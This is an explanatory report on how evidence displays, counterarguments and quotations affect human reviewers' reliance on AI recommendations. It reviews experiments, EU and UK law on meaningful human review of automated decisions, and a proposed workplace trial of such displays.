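Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-Driven Decision Support*, proposes decision aids that directly help people weigh the evidence, an approach he calls evaluative AI. He imagines two friends. Bluster always gives you an answer and defends it, while Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it. Existing decision aids resemble Bluster, and Miller thinks they should be more like Prudence.

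It is closer to a two-sided rationale without a verdict than to a contrastive rationale, which defends a recommendation. But the reviewer chooses which options to explore and sees evidence for and against each one. The analyser in the news-sorting experiment by Ma and colleagues worked in much the same way.

When Miller described the two friends during a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. People who have to do the work may feel differently, as most participants did in the house-price experiment by Tian and colleagues. Miller also limits his proposal to infrequent, fairly high-stakes decisions that people have time to explore, which excludes an official with 80 heating claims to review in a day.

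One way to measure how strongly a fact supports an option is its weight of evidence. For a hypothesis *h* and a fact *x*, this is

log [P(*x* | *h*) / P(*x* | not *h*)],

the logarithm of how many times likelier the fact is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. With logarithms to base 10, a weight of 1 means that the fact is ten times likelier if the hypothesis is true.

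Suppose an agency's records show how often two facts appear in heating claims that proved eligible and in claims that proved ineligible.

| Fact in the file | Eligible claims | Ineligible claims | Ratio | Weight for "eligible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank statement above the limit | 10% | 60% | 1/6 | −0.78 |
| Recent invoice for an urgent repair | 20% | 2% | 10 | +1.00 |

The weights add up to +0.22, so the two facts together are about 1.7 times as likely in an eligible claim as in an ineligible one. If half of all claims are eligible, a claim with both facts has a 63% chance of being eligible.

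Adding the weights is correct only if the two facts occur independently among eligible applicants and among ineligible ones. Here they probably don't, since an eligible applicant whose statement is above the limit will usually have a document that explains it. If 80% of those applicants have an invoice, compared with 2% of ineligible applicants above the limit, the ratio for the invoice is 40 instead of 10, and the chance of eligibility is 87% instead of 63%. Numerical weights let a reviewer see how the evidence was weighed, but the weighing can still be wrong.

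A language model asked to list the evidence for and against a claim doesn't automatically have such frequencies. The two main experiments on Miller's idea used simpler statistical models.

### Two experiments with different results

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked 302 people to judge whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. Participants saw six facts about each house, such as its age and location. One group also saw the model's prediction and the weight of evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence without being told which price it was about. A third saw the evidence for and against each of the three prices, but no prediction.

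| What participants saw | Matched the model when it was right | Matched the model when it was wrong | Gap (before rounding) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 82% | 74% | 8 points | 0.29 |
| Evidence for an unnamed price | 59% | 54% | 5 points | 0.30 |
| Evidence for all three prices | 76% | 53% | 22 points | 0.27 |

People who saw the evidence for all three prices had significantly lower (better) Brier scores than either other group, and took no longer. They were also much better at telling the model's right predictions from its wrong ones.

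The second group helps separate two changes that were combined in the fact-checking study by Si and colleagues, where the two-sided rationale both added an opposing case and hid the verdict. In this study, hiding the prediction alone reduced overreliance from 74% to 54%. Adding evidence for the other prices hardly reduced it further, but did prevent most of the rise in underreliance. The comparison is imperfect because evidence for an unnamed price is confusing, and many people in the second group ignored it.

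Le and colleagues chose the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them, which favours any design that makes people rely on it less. Compared with the prediction group, people who saw all the evidence matched right predictions about 7 points less often and wrong ones about 21 points less often. By the earlier break-even formula, the model would have to be wrong at least 24% of the time for the evidence to produce more right answers than the prediction. (The threshold could be higher, since someone who avoids one wrong price may choose another.)

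*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no such benefit. Its 375 participants estimated the probability that each of four people earned more than the median income. Brier scores did not differ significantly among the five groups compared (p = .154).

| What participants saw | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
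| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence for and against, behind two buttons | 0.230 | 52 |

The last group tested Miller's proposal, since its members could decide when to look at the evidence. Only 63% opened both sides for all four people. Those who did usually clicked the two buttons within a few seconds of each other, which doesn't suggest careful study of either side. When asked how they had decided, they mentioned an average of 1.6 facts about the person, compared with 3.1 among participants who had no AI. Even without a recommendation, they still left some of the thinking to the system.

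Several things differed between the experiments.

| | Le and colleagues | Kornowicz |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about each case | 6 | 20 |
| Judgements per person | 12 | 4 |
| How often the model was wrong | Half the time | About a quarter of the time |
| How the evidence appeared | Charts, always visible | Charts and text, after a click |
| Group without AI | No | Yes |

Having to click a button to see the evidence may have mattered most. Kornowicz suggests that some participants may not have thought the evidence worth their time. Clicking takes little effort, but readers have to do it before they know whether the evidence will be useful. Participants who saw the evidence without having to click scored better than those who also saw a recommendation (0.185 against 0.201, where lower is better). The house-price experiment found a difference in the same direction, although the difference here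 could easily be due to chance.

The error rates may explain the rest. Kornowicz's model was wrong about 25% of the time, almost exactly the break-even rate from the house-price experiment, so one would expect little or no benefit. The comparison is rough because the tasks and measures differ.

Leaving out the recommendation doesn't help when the evidence itself is misleading, because anyone who adds up the evidence reaches the same conclusion. For one house in the house-price experiment, all the evidence for a medium price was positive and there was strong evidence against a high price. Every participant who saw this evidence chose medium, but the price was high.

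### Whether a recommendation changes how much evidence people need

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) looked for effects that don't show up in accuracy. In their experiment, 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. GPT-4 produced the AI's output, which was right 70% of the time. Some participants saw a recommendation, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. Others saw only the evidence, and a control group had no AI.

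The researchers separated two things that determine a person's mistakes. If *H* is the share of real themes that someone accepts, *F* is the share of false themes they accept, and Z converts a share into standard deviations on the normal curve, then

sensitivity = Z(*H*) − Z(*F*)

threshold = −½[Z(*H*) + Z(*F*)].

Sensitivity is the ability to tell real themes from false ones. The threshold is how much evidence someone needs before saying a theme is there.

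Overall accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups. But all three groups that saw a recommendation had lower thresholds than the control group, while the group that saw only evidence did not. Knowing more about the task did not protect people from this effect. Thresholds were lower by 0.19 with the recommendation alone, 0.34 with an explanation and 0.21 with the exploration tools.

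Accuracy can barely change despite such a shift. For example, someone who accepts 70% of real themes and 30% of false ones has a threshold of zero. If that threshold falls by 0.34 and sensitivity stays the same, they will accept 81% of real themes and 43% of false ones. With equal numbers of real and false themes, their accuracy falls only from 70% to 69%.

Tools for exploring alternatives did not restore the original threshold for saying that a theme was present. This is a warning for anyone who plans to add an opposing case to a visible recommendation, but it isn't conclusive. Participants had to explore the alternatives themselves, whereas an opposing case would put one in front of them. A lower threshold also isn't necessarily worse, since people without AI were already reluctant to say that a theme was present. Finally, the threshold measures a tendency to say yes, which isn't the same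 as a tendency to agree with the AI.

The people who worked from evidence alone took the longest, at 48.5 seconds per judgement, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose building evidence-only systems on formal argumentation, the approach behind ArgLLM-App, so that several models could supply and dispute the evidence. Their position paper doesn't test whether people would make better decisions with these systems.

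### Quotations without an argument

Evidence can also be much simpler than a weighted list. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared nine kinds of help with checking sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. Each group of about 72 people saw different parts of that output, and one more group had no help. One display, which the researchers call debate, was in effect a two-sided rationale with quotations. It gave two complete outputs, one concluding that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't.

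The results below are for 280 sentences about which the AI was unsure. Its verdict was right for 60.5% of them.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than with no help |
| Arguments for both verdicts | Not detectably different from no help | Not detectably different from no help |

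Quotations were the only form of help that significantly improved accuracy overall, from 69.3% to 73.3% (p = .023). People also did significantly better with quotations alone than with arguments for both verdicts (p = .003). The two-sided display contained quotations too, so the arguments seem to have cancelled their benefit. Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored that display. This direct comparison favors plain evidence over an opposing case, which fits the result from the group that read only Wikipedia paragraphs in the study by Si and colleagues.

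In a later round, after many participants had practised, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences was 83%, up from 75%. Quotations no longer helped with the doubtful sentences (p = .647), and showing the AI's full output with its confidence made people less accurate than they were without help (p = .004).

The researchers also let the AI judge the sentences it was confident about and sent the rest to people. The AI alone was right 87.7% of the time. Splitting the work this way raised accuracy to 89.3% with unaided people and 91.3% with people who had quotations, using majority votes in both cases. Practice may explain some of that two-point difference, since the quotation round came later and practised people without quotations eventually reached 90.3%.

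*Show me the evidence* shows that people were less likely to open all the evidence when an explanation appeared next to it. Of the participants who saw no explanation, 83% opened every passage, compared with 55% of those who read about the AI's uncertainty and 57% of those who read a justification of its verdict. The groups still relied on the AI about equally. The AI was wrong on four of the eight claims, and participants overall used its verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong.

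That is a gap of 37 points, wider than in most of the experiments on opposing cases. Easy access may be part of the reason. Only three of the 208 participants never opened any evidence, whereas in earlier studies people followed links to outside sources between 10% and 28% of the time. But every participant had both the evidence and the verdict, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Participants could also choose to do "more research" instead of using the verdict, an easier alternative than most reviewers have. In early trials, the researchers asked whether the claim was true, and people became so absorbed in the evidence that they ignored the AI. The researchers changed the question and added a time limit to prevent this. An agency that wants independent review might prefer the original behaviour.

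Selecting quotations still gives the AI some influence. It can leave out the passage that matters or quote one out of context, and people may judge the rest by superficial features. Participants in this experiment didn't know where the passages came from, and some took statistics as a sign of a reliable source.

The figures in the following table come from different tasks and comparison groups, so they can't rank the four designs.

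| Design | What the reviewer has to verify | Measured benefit | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing case | Whether the other side's argument is sound and outweighs the rationale | People accepted wrong answers 11 to 21 points less often than with a one-sided explanation | People also reject more right answers, and style can sway them |
| Critique | Whether each flaw is real and serious enough to change the decision | People found about 50% more flaws in summaries | Invented flaws waste time, and errors of weighing are easy to miss |
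| Evidence for and against each option, no recommendation | Whether the evidence is accurate and which option it favours overall | People matched wrong predictions 53% of the time, against 74% with a recommendation | A second experiment found no benefit, and one-sided evidence can point to the wrong option |
| Quotations without an argument | Whether the quotations support the claim and anything important is missing | Accuracy on doubtful sentences rose by four points | The benefit disappeared once people had practised |

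## What would an attached counterargument add to legally required human review?

For some decisions, an organisation needs a human reviewer to comply with the law. The reviewer must assess the case and be ready to change the outcome. Attaching a counterargument to each recommendation could help reviewers do this, but it could also make a careless review look thorough. None of the laws and guidance described below requires a counterargument, and attaching one would not make a review lawful.

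### What the rules require

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) deals with human review indirectly. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. When the exception rests on a contract or consent, the person can still give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

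If a reviewer takes part before the decision is made, Article 22 may therefore not apply, which gives organisations a reason to put someone nominally in charge. Europe's data protection regulators anticipated this, and their guidelines require oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", as Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* explains. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must thoroughly assess all the relevant data. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's regulator, the AEPD, adds that organisations should record how far a human is involved and at what stage. In the heating claim, the relevant data include the boiler invoice and the engineer's report, so a reviewer who compared two model-written texts without opening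 the file would not have assessed all the relevant data.

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's version of Article 22, and the new rules have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and ministers can define by regulation what counts as meaningful in particular cases. Organisations may take significant decisions without a human, except in some restricted cases such as most decisions based on health data. They must tell the people affected about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Meaningful involvement therefore usually determines whether these safeguards apply in the UK, while in the EU it can determine whether the decision is allowed.

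For now, the most detailed account of the term is draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) lists five criteria. A counterargument is more relevant to some of them than to others.

| What the reviewer should do or have | What an opposing case could add |
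|---|---|
| Assess the decision while it can still change | An objection to assess, if the reviewer reads it |
| Be able to influence the outcome | Nothing |
| Have discretion and authority to alter the decision | Nothing |
| Have the training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks | Little, since it doesn't show how the model reached its recommendation |
| Take the relevant data and factors into account | A pointer to a document the rationale left out |

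The reviewer should apply these criteria to every decision about a person, so occasional spot checks are not enough. The organisation should also record how the human was involved. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the ICO planned to publish the final guidance in summer 2026, and a statutory code that courts must take into account is not expected to take effect until 2027.

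Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, including those that assess eligibility for public benefits, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to override the system's output and to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, which the article explicitly calls automation bias. The 2026 Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, credit and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

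Awareness may be a weak remedy, as telling people to be objective was in the 1984 consider-the-opposite experiments. That is a reason to do more than Article 14 requires, for example by attaching an opposing case, but it doesn't make doing so a legal duty.

### When following a score is already a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has considered what happens when a human makes the final decision but relies heavily on a machine. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA disclosed her score and broadly how it calculated scores, but not which facts it had used or how it had weighted them. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

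The Court disagreed. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 when a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing and the bank would usually be unable to explain a score it hadn't calculated.

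Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* takes this to mean that having humans involved at the banks didn't help, because they followed the scores in almost every case. The same reasoning might cover an agency whose officials nearly always follow a model's recommendations. But the judgment was about a score that one company passed to another, and the Court relied partly on the gap this created. When an agency runs its own model, there is no second company, so a court might analyse its decisions differently.

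A high rate of agreement is also weak evidence of rubber-stamping, because a careful reviewer will agree with a good model most of the time. The ICO took account of this in an earlier blog post. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO was concerned about reviewers who routinely agree with the outputs and "cannot demonstrate they have genuinely assessed" them.

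An opposing case could lower the agreement rate and still make decisions worse. If reviewers who had accepted everything from a usually accurate model began rejecting one recommendation in ten regardless of merit, most of their rejections would be mistakes. A regulator who looked only at the agreement rate would think the reviewers had become more independent.

In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber about €825 million under Article 22 and a related duty to inform people, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's automated systems had suspended drivers suspected of fraud and deactivated those with low ratings. Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026) reports that Uber will appeal, and that the company says it ended these practices by 2022 and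 now has humans review suspensions. A company that relies on human review in this way needs reviewers who do more than confirm what the system proposes.

### How review fails in practice

Human review can easily become a formality in recruitment. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the regulator ICO, examines how employers use tools that score job applicants. Most employers believed the tools only supported their decisions, because a manager looked at the scores and chose who went through. But the ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look properly at low-scoring candidates.

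In one of the ICO's case studies, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green and gives the manager each person's answers. The manager has been trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a person submitted them. Green candidates in the same process may receive a proper review.

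A counterargument attached to the file of a candidate scored red wouldn't help if the manager never opens the file. The employer would have to put it where the manager already looks, perhaps as one line beside the red score, such as "Low score for experience, but her answer describes four years in the same role." A manager with 300 applicants might stop reading those lines too.

Human rights and privacy groups worry that organisations will exploit such formalities. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, objected that if ICO guidance covered only decisions without meaningful human involvement, it would leave a "massive loophole" for people who act solely on a system's conclusion. Under the ICO's position in the recruitment report, a manager who simply applies the score is not meaningfully involved, which formally closes the loophole, but someone still has to find out that the manager is doing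 this.

### Grounds to disagree

A reviewer with full authority to overturn a recommendation may still hesitate to do so. The model's rationale already explains her decision if she agrees with it, but if she disagrees, she has to find her own reasons and perhaps defend them to a supervisor. An attached counterargument makes disagreeing easier because it gives her a draft of those reasons. In the heating claim, she could cite the invoice and the engineer's report and grant the application.

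An attached counterargument fits the purpose of the rules fairly well. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*, an earlier version of the guidance, said that a process wasn't solely automated if someone "weighs up and interprets the result" before applying it. It is easier to weigh a recommendation alongside an argument against it. But that argument also makes it easier to overturn a correct recommendation, so the break-even calculation applies to officials too.

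Counterarguments also take up the reviewer's time. If an official has 80 claims to decide in an eight-hour day, she has six minutes for each. Reading a 100-word counterargument takes about 25 seconds at an ordinary reading speed, or 33 minutes over the day. That is 7% of her time before she has checked anything. If the agency doesn't reduce her caseload, she may spend less time reading the files, which is the part of the review that the European guidelines emphasize most.

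### A record of scrutiny that did not take place

An agency might be tempted to meet the ICO's record-keeping requirement by storing the recommendation, the rationale, the opposing case and a ticked box marked "counterargument considered". The file would look the same whether the reviewer had spent ten minutes on the claim or three seconds. It would also look more thorough than a file without an opposing case, so an agency that cared mainly about passing an audit might attach counterarguments for that reason alone.

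Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, analyses a similar problem with AI agents that write software. If oversight requires only a person's approval, someone who understood nothing can satisfy it. He proposes that each important decision should come with the condition that would have reversed it, in a form others can test. A second reader should then be able to predict from the record what would happen if the facts changed.

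For the heating claim, the reviewer might write, "Refused because the boiler payment was not necessary. I would have granted the claim if the old boiler had been unsafe." Anyone with the file could compare this with the engineer's report and see that the reviewer's own condition for granting the claim was met. A ticked box would give them no reasoning to compare with the report. Stating the condition also takes less writing than a full reply to the opposing case, which matters when a reviewer has six minutes for a claim.

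Lumbroso supports the proposal mainly with examples from his own software projects, which he presents as illustrations, so it isn't known whether officials would write honest conditions under time pressure. They might paste in a sentence from the rationale or have a model write the conditions. He also discusses research on felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges who saw the same risk score used their discretion in racially patterned ways. The judges didn't have to record their reasons for each choice, so the pattern became visible only when researchers analysed many cases. Letting reviewers depart from a score therefore doesn't guarantee fair decisions. An opposing case that encourages departures could worsen such a pattern if reviewers act on it for some applicants and ignore it for others.

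### Should the affected person see it?

Suppose the agency refuses the heating claim and the applicant asks why. The opposing case already contains her strongest ground for a challenge. If she sees it, she learns that the boiler invoice matters and that she should send the engineer's report if the agency has overlooked it. Otherwise, she may write about how cold her house is, which the rules don't take into account.

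A counterargument doesn't satisfy the rights to an explanation that EU law gives people. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, decided in 2025), a mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that a person in this position is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A mathematical formula is not enough, because most people couldn't understand it. The Court suggested that explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. If the company says an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

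The word "actually" rules out the opposing case, which may be unrelated to the basis of the recommendation. The Court's suggestion about different data is closer to Lumbroso's condition. "You would have qualified with savings of £9,300" would help her and be testable, provided the agency had run the system with that figure and seen the result change.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to clear and meaningful explanations when an organisation bases certain significant decisions on a high-risk system's output. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. If a reviewer departs from the recommendation because of a counterargument, the explanation should include that counterargument as one of her reasons. If she rejects the counterargument, her reason for doing so is more useful to the applicant than the counterargument itself.

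The applicant might be able to get the opposing case anyway. The GDPR gives people access to their personal data, and a paragraph about a named woman's savings and boiler probably counts as personal data. When an agency writes instructions for the model, it should therefore assume that applicants may read the output.

Disclosing a confident but mistaken opposing case could encourage hopeless appeals, or lead someone to argue a weak point and miss a strong one. Staff who expect a lawyer to quote the text back at them may also ask for milder counterarguments, which would be less useful to the reviewer. But disclosure also gives the agency a reason to make sure that somebody really considered the objection, since an unanswered one would look bad at an appeal. A sensible compromise would be to send the opposing case with every refusal but not with approvals, since people whose claims succeed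 have little use for a case against them. The agency would label the text as written by a model on instruction, and include the reviewer's own reason for rejecting it and a separate explanation of how the system was used.

### Testing the design at work

None of the experiments on opposing cases described so far took place in an agency, court, insurer or lender deciding real cases. Most used online participants who had no caseload, supervisor or appeals to worry about. An organisation that wants to know whether an opposing case would help its own reviewers would have to test it. Mondaq's *ICO blogs on meaningfulness of human involvement in AI systems* reports that the ICO has encouraged something similar, advising designers to consider how reviewers think and behave and suggesting that it may help to test options with them early on.

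An agency could start with closed files in which an appeal or an expert panel has settled the right answer. It would run them through the model and keep the recommendations, including the wrong ones. The model's own errors are better than planted ones, which may be easier to spot or of a different kind. The agency would then mix these files into reviewers' ordinary work and make sure that decisions on them never reach an applicant. Reviewers should know that test files exist but not which ones they are, and their managers shouldn't use the results to discipline them.

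The agency would then assign each reviewer at random to one of three displays:

1. The recommendation and its rationale.
2. The recommendation, its rationale and a counterargument.
3. The recommendation, its rationale and links to the documents that the counterargument would cite, without the argument.

The third display is included because plain quotations did better than arguments for both verdicts in the experiment by Jain and colleagues. If the third display works as well as the second, the agency can give its reviewers the documents without the arguments.

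Test files should contain wrong recommendations about as often as real files do, since reviewers who meet one in every second file will probably become unusually suspicious. If one recommendation in 20 is wrong, each reviewer has to judge 400 test files to see 20 wrong ones. If she reviews 80 files a day and a fifth of them are tests, this takes 25 working days.

The number of reviewers matters more than the number of files, because some people are generally stricter than others and many judgements by one person partly repeat the same information. If a comparison would need *n* independent judgements per display, and each reviewer makes *m* of them, the number of reviewers needed is about

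*n*[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ] / *m*,

where ρ is the share of the variation that comes from differences between reviewers. Suppose ρ is 0.1, and the agency wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrong acceptances from 60% to 45%, using the usual 5% significance level. That would take 170 independent judgements per display, and so about 25 reviewers.

Detecting the harm takes more reviewers than detecting the benefit. If the counterargument doubled wrong rejections from 5% to 10%, the agency would need about 45 reviewers per display to have the same chance of noticing, even though each judges 380 correct recommendations. With 25 reviewers per display, it could easily confirm the benefit and miss the larger harm. On these figures, the counterargument would correct seven or eight errors per 1,000 claims and introduce about 48.

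A smaller agency could have each reviewer use one display for several weeks and then the other, in random order. Comparing each reviewer's decisions under the two displays removes much of the effect of some reviewers being stricter than others, though habits from the first display may carry over to the second.

Besides wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, the agency should record how long each case takes and which documents the reviewer opens before deciding. If reviewers with the counterargument reject more recommendations but don't open the invoice more often, they have probably only changed which text they defer to. If they do open it more often, and most of the additional recommendations they reject are wrong, the counterargument is making them check.

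The results should also be split by week. Some groups in the experiment by Chiang and colleagues got tired of a devil's advocate within a single session, and an official might see thousands of counterarguments in a few months. A display that reduces wrong acceptances in the first week but has no effect by the fifth would be worse than no display, because the agency would keep filing the counterarguments as evidence of review.
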